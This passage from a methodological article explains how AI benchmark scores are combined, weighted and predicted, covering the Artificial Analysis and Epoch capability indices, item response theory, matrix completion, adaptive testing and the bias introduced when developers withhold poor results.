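- The order of two models depends only on how each benchmark ranks those two.

Mean rank and win rate break the last condition, as the example with Z showed. Pairwise majority, in which one model beats another if it wins on more benchmarks, meets that condition, so X stays ahead of Y whether or not Z is included. But it can produce a cycle, in which each model loses to another and none is best. On HELM's formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length.

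How often this matters depends on the first condition, which covers combinations of rankings that may never occur. Gordienko and colleagues found a cycle in 51 of 57 subjects, but only by searching through different sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures. Across a broad range of model sets and measures, majority voting gave a coherent ranking about 94% of the time. It always did so with three accuracy measures, as expected, since these differ mainly in how strictly they match the answer. With one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures, it did so 81% of the time. They also prove that cycles can't occur under certain patterns of agreement. One such pattern holds if the models can be ordered, for example from small to large, so that each measure has one best point in the order and results get worse in both directions away from it.

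Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because they use more than rankings. Adding model Z can't change the arithmetic mean of X or Y. But averaging assumes that points on different benchmarks are worth the same, and *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) shows how fragile this makes a ranking. Replacing some of the correct answers in a test's answer key with random ones shrinks the expected gaps between models on that test but keeps their expected order. In an invented example, X scores 80% on a test with four options per question and 60% on a second test, while Y scores 70% and 68%, so X has the higher average, 70% to 69%. If half the answers in the first test's key become random, X's expected score on it falls to 52.5% and Y's to 47.5%. Y then has the higher average, about 58% to 56%.

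Zhang and Hardt measured how far changes of this kind could move models up or down in seven collections of benchmarks, or suites, that average scores. For eleven suites that use win rates, the change was to add or remove other models. They compared this sensitivity with each suite's diversity, meaning how much its $n$ benchmarks disagree about the order of $M$ models:

$$\text{diversity} = 1-\frac{12\sum_m (R_m-\bar R)^2}{n^2(M^3-M)}.$$

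Here $R_m$ is the sum of model $m$'s ranks and $\bar R$ is the average of those sums. Diversity is zero if all benchmarks rank the models in the same order and close to one if the orders look random. For X, Y and Z it is 0.72.

In both kinds of suite, more diversity went with less stability. No suite combined the two better than a straight line between a suite that repeats one test and a suite of random rankings. Zhang and Hardt observed this pattern in 18 suites, and it doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem. They measured stability under the worst changes they could find, so a typical change would do less damage. The pattern makes sense because the method of combining benchmarks hardly matters when they all give the same order, but decides the result when they disagree.

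*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposed replacing the mean score with rules from voting theory. The Elo ratings that Artificial Analysis uses also depend on a model's opponents. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model joins the index so that later arrivals can't change it, but models that joined at different times have still met different opponents.

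### Weights and overlap

Most published indices are weighted averages, $\sum_j w_j s_j$, with weights that add up to 1. Equal weights are also a choice, and leaving a benchmark out gives it a weight of zero. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53 in version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, which gave 10% each to Terminal-Bench 4.0 and SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench to Fable 5.1's 52.0%, while Fable 5.1 did better on SciCode. Moving five percentage points of weight from SciCode to Terminal-Bench would have raised Astra's score relative to Fable 5.1's by at least 0.36 points, possibly enough to break the tie.

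A benchmark's influence on an average can differ greatly from its stated weight, because it also depends on how far apart the models' scores are. The six models in OpenAI's launch table were within 3.4 points of each other on GPQA Diamond, so even with a weight of 10%, the benchmark could separate their averages by at most 0.34 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond on 4 September because models had saturated it.

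Weights should depend on the intended use. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for fields such as law and finance, weighted by how often each field uses each skill. Fable 5 led all of them in July, but the ranking of the models below it varied considerably by field. Weighting by frequency is a sensible start, though a rare task can matter more than a common one if mistakes on it are more serious.

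Benchmarks that test the same skill unintentionally give it extra weight in an average. If three of five equally weighted benchmarks test coding, coding makes up 60% of the average. The usual remedy is to average within categories first and then across them, but benchmarks in different categories can still overlap. Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index gives 25% each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 10% of the weight under coding, and Terminal-Bench-Science has 15% under science. Both consist of command-line tasks, so a model that is good at using the command line has an advantage on a quarter of the index.

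Weights also affect which tests are worth gaming. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on a benchmark's data as a way of manipulating the overall ranking, with a difficulty that varies by benchmark. In a weighted average, the best targets are heavily weighted tests that are easy to train on. Private tests are harder to train on, and Artificial Analysis doubled their share of the index to 40% in version 4.2.

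### When an index changes version

GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on one version of the Artificial Analysis index and 53 on version 4.3. The score dropped because Artificial Analysis had replaced several tests with harder ones, not because the model had lost any ability. The two scores measure performance on different sets of tests.

Artificial Analysis revises its index often enough to make any simple chart of progress unreliable. The top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 came out in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. By August, Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 with 63, and in September it had 51 on version 4.3. Small updates also change scores, as in August, when better grading raised them slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

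Adding a constant can't convert scores from one version to another, because a new set of tests changes the gaps between models. Opus 5's score fell 12 points between August and September, while Astra's fell eight between the two versions that include it. Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by four points on version 4.2 and by six on version 4.3.

The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), reports a larger shift when version 5 came out in October. The gap between the overall leader and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (whose weights were not yet available), grew from three points to 12. The site attributes this to version 5's greater use of private tests, which removes gains from training toward public ones. That may be right, but version 5 also gives more weight to long, multi-step tasks, and the total score doesn't show how much each change contributed.

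The safest way to compare models over time is to test them all on one version, which means retesting the older models. Artificial Analysis has also introduced a Progress Index, which places models released since November 2022 on one scale using a method based on Epoch's.

### When to report an average, a profile or both

A profile lists a model's scores by benchmark or category. Profiles take up more space than averages and don't always identify a best model, but comparing them shows when the top model depends on how the scores are weighted.

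| Report | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An average | The benchmarks measure much the same ability on comparable scales and mostly agree on the order | Several sets of school mathematics problems |
| A profile | The decision depends on one ability or on a minimum in each, or a change has helped one ability and hurt another | Choosing a coding assistant; checking for dangerous abilities |
| Both | Readers want a general comparison, but the models have different strengths | A public leaderboard |

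An average is especially misleading when scores move in opposite directions. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without a large amount of pure program code, keeping the total amount of training data the same. The code made the models much better at programming but lowered their results on mathematics benchmarks by 14.38% overall. Someone who saw only the average of the programming and mathematics scores might conclude that the code had little effect.

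Before publishing an average, an evaluator should check whether the models' ranking stays the same under other reasonable choices. If one model scores at least as well as another on every benchmark, it can't rank below that model under any of the means or weights described here. Gemini 3 Pro came close to this in Fourati's table, leading on 16 of the 17 benchmarks, and ranked first for every $p$ from −1 to 1. The order of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed with $p$, so the evaluator should report that Gemini led and the other two had different strengths. This conclusion applies only to these 17 benchmarks, which Google chose.

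If the models can't be fully ranked, a shortlist may be enough. Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats each of the others by majority and, if there isn't one, for the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tests, they got a full ranking on 40 of 80 datasets and a clear winner on another 21. They could shorten the list on 18 of the remaining 19.

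Evaluators should always report the version of the index, the weights and the type of mean. If a profile appears next to a published total, readers also need to know whether the two use the same formula. Raschka, who runs an online gallery of language models, shows both and warns readers not to reconstruct the total from the profile.

Averaging requires more caution when some scores are missing. An evaluator can drop either the models or the benchmarks with missing scores. Gordienko and colleagues, for example, dropped a Gemini model that had scores for only five of 57 subjects. Either choice can remove the newest models or the hardest tests. If too little data remains, publishing the individual scores with the gaps shown is better than averaging the available ones.

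## Estimating capability and missing scores from an incomplete table

An evaluator can keep models and benchmarks in a score matrix even when some scores are missing. If one underlying ability drives a model's scores, its known scores contain information about the missing ones. Statisticians call this unobserved ability a latent capability. The standard way to estimate it is item response theory, which places the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests on one scale. Educational testers developed this family of statistical models to compare students who took different exams.

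NIST estimated the difficulty of single questions with a method closely related to the ECI's. The ECI instead treats a whole benchmark as one item, because developers often publish an overall score without the results for each question.

### From capability to an expected score

Let $C_m$ be the capability of model $m$ and $D_b$ the difficulty of benchmark $b$. Like NIST's method, item response theory works with the logarithm of the odds, which it assumes to rise in a straight line with $C_m - D_b$:

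$$\log\frac{s_{mb}}{1-s_{mb}} = \alpha_b(C_m-D_b).$$

Solving for the expected score $s_{mb}$ gives the equation behind the ECI:

$$s_{mb} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how fast the expected score changes with capability around that point. The slope is steep if the benchmark's items are all about equally hard, because a model that can solve one can solve most of them, and shallow if the benchmark mixes easy and hard items.

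Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. In September, Astra led Fable 5.1 by two ECI points. If two models both score near 50%, a two-point lead corresponds to about 4 percentage points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and about 10 on one with ARC-AGI's.

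### Linking models through shared tests

This is the same invented table in which averaging the available scores put model A far ahead. The numbers in brackets are the log odds of each score $s$, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% (2.94) | 70% (0.85) | – |
| B | – | 80% (1.39) | 30% (−0.85) |
| C | 90% (2.20) | – | 20% (−1.39) |

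With every slope set to 1, the log odds should equal $C_m - D_b$. When two models take the same benchmark, the difficulty cancels out, so the gap between their log odds estimates the gap between their capabilities. A leads C by 0.75 on the easy benchmark, and B leads C by 0.54 on the hard one. Subtracting the second gap from the first puts A ahead of B by 0.21, and this comparison would work even if A and B had never taken the same benchmark.

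But A and B both took the medium benchmark, and B leads by 0.54 there. No set of capabilities fits all three gaps exactly. The least-squares method chooses the capabilities and difficulties that minimize the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted log odds. With C's capability set to 0, A's is about 0.50 and B's is 0.79, so B leads A by 0.29. This estimate combines the direct and indirect comparisons, and the direct one gets twice the weight because the indirect one uses two benchmarks and includes noise from both.

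The same fit gives difficulties of −2.32, −0.47 and 1.51, which are enough to fill in the blanks:

$$\text{A, hard: } \sigma(0.50-1.51)\approx 27\%, \qquad \text{B, easy: } \sigma(0.79+2.32)\approx 96\%, \qquad \text{C, medium: } \sigma(0+0.47)\approx 62\%.$$

With the table filled in, the averages are about 69 for B, 64 for A and 57 for C, the same order as in the head-to-head results. That order depends heavily on the medium benchmark, without which the fit would put A ahead of B.

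All the slopes had to be set to 1 here because estimating them too would leave seven unknowns and only six scores, so many different answers would fit perfectly. Real tables need much more overlap, and they don't always have it. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, looked at 165 models in the Every Eval Ever database and found that 59% of model pairs had no benchmark in common. The models in such a pair can only be compared through other models. If no chain of shared benchmarks connects two groups of models, the scores can't show which group is better.

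### Why the scale needs two fixed points

Predicted scores depend only on the difference $C_m - D_b$ multiplied by a slope, so they stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. The data therefore can't determine where zero is on the scale or how large a unit is. Whoever fits the model has to choose both, much as Celsius fixed a thermometer's scale with the freezing and boiling points of water.

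Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the invented table, setting C at 130 and B at 150 would put A at about 142.6 without changing the predicted scores. (The earlier fit needed only one reference point because fixing the slopes at 1 already set the unit's size.) An ECI of 150 is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores on the scale. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, equal gaps on the scale should in theory represent equally impressive gains, but other quantities of interest need not rise in proportion.

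### How Epoch fits the index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) published the first version of the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which filled about a fifth of the table, and they left out any model with three or fewer scores. They estimated all 253 free parameters at once by least squares, fitting the scores themselves rather than their log odds. They also penalized large parameter values (regularization) to keep estimates from becoming extreme where the scores barely constrain them. As reference points, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1.

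In cross-validation, which hides some scores and predicts them from the rest, the mean squared error was 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The method therefore gives a rough estimate of a model's performance, but can't tell which of two closely matched models would score higher on a single benchmark. A curve made of straight lines did just as well as the S-shaped logistic curve, so the data support a common scale more than they support the logistic function in particular.

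The predictions fit better on benchmarks with more scores. The average $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Some of the misses followed a pattern, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and several Claude models doing worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test with images. Epoch warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

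Ho and colleagues also warn that they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Nearly all models score close to zero on these, where the curve is almost flat. For a benchmark with a slope of 1 and a model with a capability of 0, a difficulty of 4 predicts a score of 1.8% and a difficulty of 6 predicts 0.2%. Noise can easily hide a gap that small. Difficulties of 0 and 2 predict scores of 50% and 12%, so one result is enough to tell them apart. Difficulty estimates for new benchmarks should become more reliable once some models do well on them.

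Using whole benchmarks as items also has a problem that ordinary averages have. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty roughly doubles its influence on the fit, even though no model has answered any new questions.

Epoch's current version is Bayesian, so it calculates a probability distribution for each capability, difficulty and slope rather than a single best value. A model's published ECI is the mean of its distribution, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The method also estimates from the data how slopes vary across benchmarks, so a benchmark with few scores gets a slope close to the typical one unless its scores clearly support a different one.

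The Bayesian version also treats noise more carefully. It assumes that scores follow a beta distribution, which, unlike a bell curve, can't go below 0 or above 1. Each benchmark has its own noise level $\sigma_b$, and the standard deviation around an expected score $\mu$ is

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

For example, a benchmark with $\sigma_b = 0.1$ has a standard deviation of 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%.

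To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling. Four near-perfect scores would not be enough, because the model might be slightly or vastly more capable than the benchmarks require. Astra's 96.0% on GPQA Diamond and 100% on ExploitBench would therefore not count toward the four. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those outside this range.

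The intervals can be several points wide. In a table of record-setting models, Epoch AI gives o1-mini an ECI of 136.6 (interval 133.0 to 138.0) and its successor o1 an ECI of 142.7 (interval 140.9 to 143.7). These intervals don't overlap, so noise is unlikely to explain o1's lead. The two reference models have no intervals because Epoch fixed their values, and every other interval describes a position relative to them. The intervals also depend on the statistical model's assumptions. Epoch's 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 is convincing only if one number describes each of them well enough and nobody has selected which scores to publish.

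### Two numbers per model

If each model's capability is a single number, any two models with the same ECI have the same predicted score on a given benchmark, even if one is better at coding and the other at mathematics. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) tried using more than one number per model. They collected scores from developers' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards into a table of 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 7.6% of the cells filled. After merging near-duplicates, they kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores filling 23.3% of the cells.

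They found that this table is approximately "rank-2", meaning that two numbers per model and two per benchmark reproduce most of it. When they hid some scores and predicted them with different numbers of factors, two factors gave the smallest error. In blocks of the table without gaps, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation. But these blocks are small. The one with the most benchmarks has 13 benchmarks and only six models, and it takes few factors to describe six models. One factor roughly tracks general capability, and the other separates coding and long-document tests from competition mathematics and web research.

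BenchPress, the method Zeng and Papailiopoulos built on this finding, is a form of matrix completion, the technique that streaming services use to predict how a viewer would rate a film from the ratings of other viewers. It has four steps:

1. Convert each percentage score to log odds. Leave results on other scales, such as ratings, as they are.
2. For each benchmark, subtract the average of the known values and divide by their standard deviation, so that every entry shows how far a model is above or below the others.
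3. Find the numbers that best reproduce the known entries.
4. Reverse the first two steps to turn each prediction back into an ordinary score.

In step 3, the predicted entry for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\hat x_{mb} = \bar x_m + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}.$$

Here $\bar x_m$ is the model's average standing on the benchmarks it has scores for, $u_{m1}$ and $u_{m2}$ are the model's two numbers, and $v_{b1}$ and $v_{b2}$ are the benchmark's. (The full formula also includes the overall average and the benchmark's average, but step 2 makes both zero.) The method, called alternating least squares, starts with random numbers, solves for the models' numbers while holding the benchmarks' fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. A penalty on large numbers keeps the method from fitting noise, and averaging over several random starts makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

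In an invented example, the log odds of a benchmark's scores have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1.5, with $v_{b1} = 0.6$ and $v_{b2} = 0.5$. Two models each have an average standing of 0.8 and $u_{m1} = 0.5$. One has $u_{m2} = -0.4$, so its predicted entry is $0.8 + 0.3 - 0.2 = 0.9$. Its log odds are then $-1 + 1.5 \times 0.9 = 0.35$, which is a predicted score of 59%. The other has $u_{m2} = 0.4$, and this difference in strengths raises its predicted score by 13 points, to 72%.

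Like subtracting each benchmark's average score, using the average standing $\bar x_m$ underestimates a model tested mostly on benchmarks reserved for strong models. The two extra factors have to correct for this.

### How accurate the predictions are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos first hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the other half and from the other models' scores. The median error was 4.6 points. They used the median because a few errors were very large. The completed table ranked two models correctly 92.1% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, and 83.8% of the time across all pairs.

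They also looked for a small set of benchmarks that would predict the rest. The best five they found were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 and a rating from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The median error was 3.93 points with these five and 4.55 points with five cheaper benchmarks.

Both figures make the predictions look more accurate than they are. Scores on the five chosen benchmarks count as predictions with zero error. With 84 models, that could be up to 420 of the 2,604 scores. The five benchmarks were also chosen because they worked well on this table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge both points and advise choosing the benchmarks again whenever the table changes.

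A more realistic test took 27 models in order of release. BenchPress predicted each model's scores using only older models' scores and a few of the model's own. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. The revealed scores again count as zero error, which explains part of the improvement. An average model in the table has 31 scores. If ten are revealed, the median of all 31 errors is the sixth smallest of the 21 prediction errors. If five are revealed, it is the 11th smallest of 26. The typical error on scores that BenchPress had to predict was therefore larger than 4.83 points with five revealed and 2.57 with ten.

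When the prompt named the models and benchmarks and included scores from five similar models, GPT-5.5 estimated the hidden scores in the first test more accurately than BenchPress, with a median error of 3.50 points. Without the names, its error rose to 4.70. The names may have helped because GPT-5.5's training data covered the models' reputations or contained the scores themselves. If it contained the scores, GPT-5.5 was reproducing results rather than predicting them.

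### When to trust a prediction

The error for some models was about 40 times as large as for others. To find out why, Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared errors across the table and also removed parts of the data to see whether the predictions got worse. A prediction is most trustworthy when:

- many models have taken the benchmark, and scores on some other benchmark closely follow its scores;
- the model has many known scores, and some other model has a very similar profile;
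- the table includes models released not long before it.

Predictions were also better for reasoning models and for models with high scores, and worse for benchmarks on which scores vary widely. The similar benchmark didn't need to be on the same subject, since removing every benchmark in the same category made no detectable difference. Having other mathematics tests in the table therefore doesn't mean that a mathematics score can be predicted accurately.

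Zeng and Papailiopoulos combined these signs by training a small model to estimate the size of each prediction's error from how much data supported the prediction and how far several prediction methods disagreed. The median error was 1.83 points for the fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated errors, and 3.10 points for the lowest three-fifths. An evaluator could accept the predictions with low estimated errors and run the tests for the rest.

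The method works poorly, as its creators admit, for a model unlike any other in the table, perhaps because it uses a new design or comes from an unfamiliar developer. Those are often the models people most want to know about. The study also included only models with at least 15 scores, so it has no evidence on sparsely tested models, including some that would qualify for the ECI.

### Choosing the next question

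Predicting from published scores costs nothing, but if an evaluator can run the model, a few well-chosen questions may add a lot. Adaptive testing picks each question on the basis of the previous answers, as some computerized school exams do. If a model with estimated ability $\theta$ has probability $p$ of solving an item with slope $\alpha$, the item's Fisher information, which measures how much the answer would narrow down $\theta$, is

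$$I = \alpha^2\,p(1-p).$$

An item gives the most information about a model's ability, $\theta$, when the model's probability of solving it, $p$, is 50%. If two items' solve rates rise equally steeply with ability, one that the model solves half the time gives about five times as much information as one that it solves 95% of the time. The evaluator gives the model the most informative item, updates the estimate of $\theta$, and repeats.

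Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* by running 65 models on every one of 109,564 items from 163 tasks. Their version gives each model one general ability and several narrower ones, and it picks the items that should most improve its predictions for the tasks of interest. In each trial, they estimated the difficulties and slopes from 55 models, then predicted how the other ten would do on tasks those ten hadn't attempted in that trial. After 16 items, the mean absolute error on 112 such tasks was below 7 points. By comparison, a score from 16 random items on a single task has a standard error of up to 12.5 points for that task alone.

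Adding items reduced the error slowly, and it took 128 to bring it below 6 points. Choosing cheaper items did more to cut costs. A question about a faulty data table cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as one about world religions. When Krumdick and colleagues chose items by their information divided by their expected length in tokens, the total needed to reach an error of 7 points fell from 141,000 tokens to 22,000.

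These results may not hold for the strongest current models. The main analysis left out reasoning models because of their cost and extra settings, though a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too. The method also can't predict results on a benchmark that no model has taken, because the tasks were new only to the ten test models, and the other 55 had already answered every question.

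Adaptive testing also needs results for individual items, preferably from models that answered the same ones. Helm and colleagues developed a method that can compare models even if they had no question in common. It converts every question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checks whether two models give similar answers to similar questions. It places models that answer alike close together on a map and predicts a model's score on a task from the scores of nearby models.

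The method was tested on 93 models from HELM and 45 from Every Eval Ever. Here are its mean absolute errors, in points out of 100, when each model had answered only one or eight questions per task.

| Method | HELM, one question | HELM, eight questions | Every Eval Ever, one question | Every Eval Ever, eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on those questions alone | 29.2 | 9.2 | 22.4 | 8.1 |
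| Item response theory | 34.8 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| The new method | 13.7 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Combination of methods | 12.6 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

The new method helps most when there is very little data. With eight questions per task on HELM, the plain score was more accurate than the new method, though a combination of methods was more accurate than either. The new method can also predict scores on tasks that a model has never attempted. With half of the tasks missing and all the models available, its error on Every Eval Ever was 7.0 points, compared with 9.6 for matrix completion. On HELM, its error was 10.4 points, compared with 10.5 for matrix completion.

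### Why blank cells are a threat

Helm and colleagues measured these errors by deleting random entries from a full table, but in real tables entries are missing for a reason. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* that standard matrix completion assumes entries are missing at random. They trained a neural network on artificial tables with many patterns of gaps, including some in which a value's size affected whether it was missing. The network predicted benchmark scores better than a simpler method on two collections and worse on two others, so this kind of training is not yet a reliable solution.

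Developers often stop running easy benchmarks on strong models, but these missing scores needn't distort the ECI's capability estimates because its equation includes both capability and difficulty. Scores missing because of refusals, like those that kept Anthropic's Fable models out of some of OpenAI's comparisons, are harder to interpret. A prediction based on the models' other scores would estimate how they might do if they answered. This is useful for judging what they know, but it would be far from the score they would actually get.

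The most harmful missing scores are those left out because they were bad. Suppose A's developer in the invented table ran the hard benchmark, got 15% and didn't publish it. The fit uses only published scores, so it fills in 27%. Including the real score lowers A's estimated capability from 0.50 to 0.21 and shrinks its lead over C by more than half. The evaluator couldn't have detected this from the published scores, because they are consistent with 27%.

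If a model's scores vary around their expected values with a standard deviation of 6 points, and its developer withholds every score below expectation, the published scores will be about 4.8 points too high on average. For a model near 50% on benchmarks with WeirdML's slope, this would raise its ECI by about 2.4 points, more than Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in September. Publishing twice as many scores selected in the same way would narrow the interval without reducing this error.

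Epoch reduces this bias by including its own tests and independent leaderboards. BenchPress is more exposed. When sources disagree about a score, it uses the developer's announcement rather than a leaderboard. Under this rule, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score would be OpenAI's 99.9% rather than the 62.7% from the Standard harness. The paper gives the share of its scores that come from a model's own developer as about half in one passage and four in five in another. Either share is large enough for selective reporting to matter.

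Ho and colleagues looked for signs of the problem in the ECI's data. They compared nine recent benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published a result with ten on which none had. If developers were tuning their models for the tests they publicize, or publishing only flattering results, models should look more capable on the nine. Models did look more capable on those, by 0.12 units on the paper's original scale, which equals two or three months of progress at the rate the paper estimates. But random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large (the average $p$ was 0.22). This is mildly reassuring, though with only 19 benchmarks the test could miss a moderate bias, and it can't detect a developer that publishes a benchmark result for one model and withholds it for the next.

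Researchers test all these methods by hiding scores they already have and predicting them, so the published error rates cover only results that someone chose to publish or collect. If developers withhold mainly disappointing results, the errors on blank cells will be larger than 4.6 points, and the predictions will tend to be too high.

### What a predicted score can't reveal

People often run a test because the result might surprise them. A predicted score can't reveal a surprise, because the prediction assumes that the model will follow the pattern of its other results. A method that relied on GPT-5.1's other results would have been unlikely to predict its 3.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, the test of understanding computer screens, and a company choosing a model to operate its software would have needed to know about that score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos similarly say that being able to infer a score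 with their method doesn't make the benchmark unnecessary, since running it can show where a model fails or whether it has seen the questions before.

This matters most for dangerous abilities. Safety tests are meant to catch a sudden jump in one narrow skill, such as building cyberattacks, and a method that relies on past patterns will tend to underestimate such a jump.

Filled-in scores also shouldn't be analyzed as if they were results. If an evaluator adds the three predictions to the invented table and fits the model again, the capability estimates stay the same, because each new entry exactly matches the model that produced it. But the table now seems to have nine scores instead of six, so any margin of error calculated from it will be too small. Predicted scores need a visible label and an interval wherever they appear.

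### Checking whether the blanks could change the answer

An evaluator who can't find out why a score is missing can still estimate how low it would have to be to change the conclusion. In the invented table, the evaluator would enter different values for A on the hard benchmark and refit each time.

| A's score on the hard benchmark | Order |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | B, C, A |
| About 9% to 43% | B, A, C |
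| Above about 43% | A, B, C |

B and C scored 30% and 20% on that benchmark, so a score above 43% for A seems unlikely, and B's lead over A is fairly safe. A score below 9% is more plausible if there is reason to suspect the developer withheld a bad result. The evaluator could then report that B leads and leave the order of A and C open, or run the hard benchmark once on A.

In a real table with thousands of blanks, trying every value in every cell is impractical. A simpler check is to refit the table without the developers' own scores and see which models change rank. Another is to lower the predicted scores for one developer's missing results by 5 or 10 points, since the developer may have left out weak results, and see whether its models keep their ranks. The testing budget should go first to the blanks that could change a decision, then to those where the prediction methods disagree most.

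## Finding out why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Filling in a missing score works only because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The prediction methods don't depend on why this happens, but the reason matters for other questions, such as whether training a model to write better code will also improve its mathematics, and whether next year's models will still follow this year's pattern.

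Epoch AI measured the pattern by checking how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the models they have in common. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if the orders are reversed. The median across pairs was 0.73. Some pairs may have only five models in common, so the correlation for any one pair can be very rough.

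Epoch's page gives a median correlation of 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, but the two numbers are swapped in its description of the analysis. The page also counts 17 benchmarks in one place and 15 in another. The first set of figures is probably right, because the page describes agreement across categories as nearly as high as agreement within them. The gap is only 0.11, so a coding test predicts the order of models on a mathematics test almost as well as another mathematics test does.

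### How much of the variation one factor explains

Researchers often summarize a table of scores with principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation.

Estimates of the first component's share range from about half to 90%. The lowest is from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), which analyzes the data behind the ECI, and the highest is from Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Two studies of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of results for open-weight models, give estimates in between. They are *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, by Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025),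 and a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, which Kearns summarizes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025).

| Study | Models and benchmarks | Treatment of blanks | Share of the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight scores, benchmarks made since 2023 | Filled in from the five most similar models | About 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 open models, 12 benchmarks | One leaderboard ran the tests | 66% |
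| Jin and colleagues | 4,576 open models, 6 benchmarks | One leaderboard ran the tests | 76% |
| Krakauer | 19 well-known models, 5 benchmarks | Left out models with any blank | 90% |

The BenchPress figure of more than 90% doesn't belong in this table because it covers two factors together and comes from small blocks of scores.

The range of models in a study has a large effect on the share. If $K$ benchmarks all correlate with each other at $r$, the first component's share is

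$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}.$$

In an invented example, a model's score on each of five benchmarks is its ability plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. If ability varies across the models with a standard deviation of 15 points, any two benchmarks correlate at $15^2/(15^2+5^2) = 0.9$ and the first principal component explains 92% of the variance in scores. If ability varies with a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the first component's share to 60%, even though one ability still drives all the scores.

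Krakauer's 19 models range from Llama 2 to DeepSeek R1, which are very far apart in ability. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations. Its METR time horizon results go back to GPT-2 XL from 2019, which almost any benchmark would rank below a model from 2025. Its Fiction.liveBench results cover only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for benchmarks to rank them differently.

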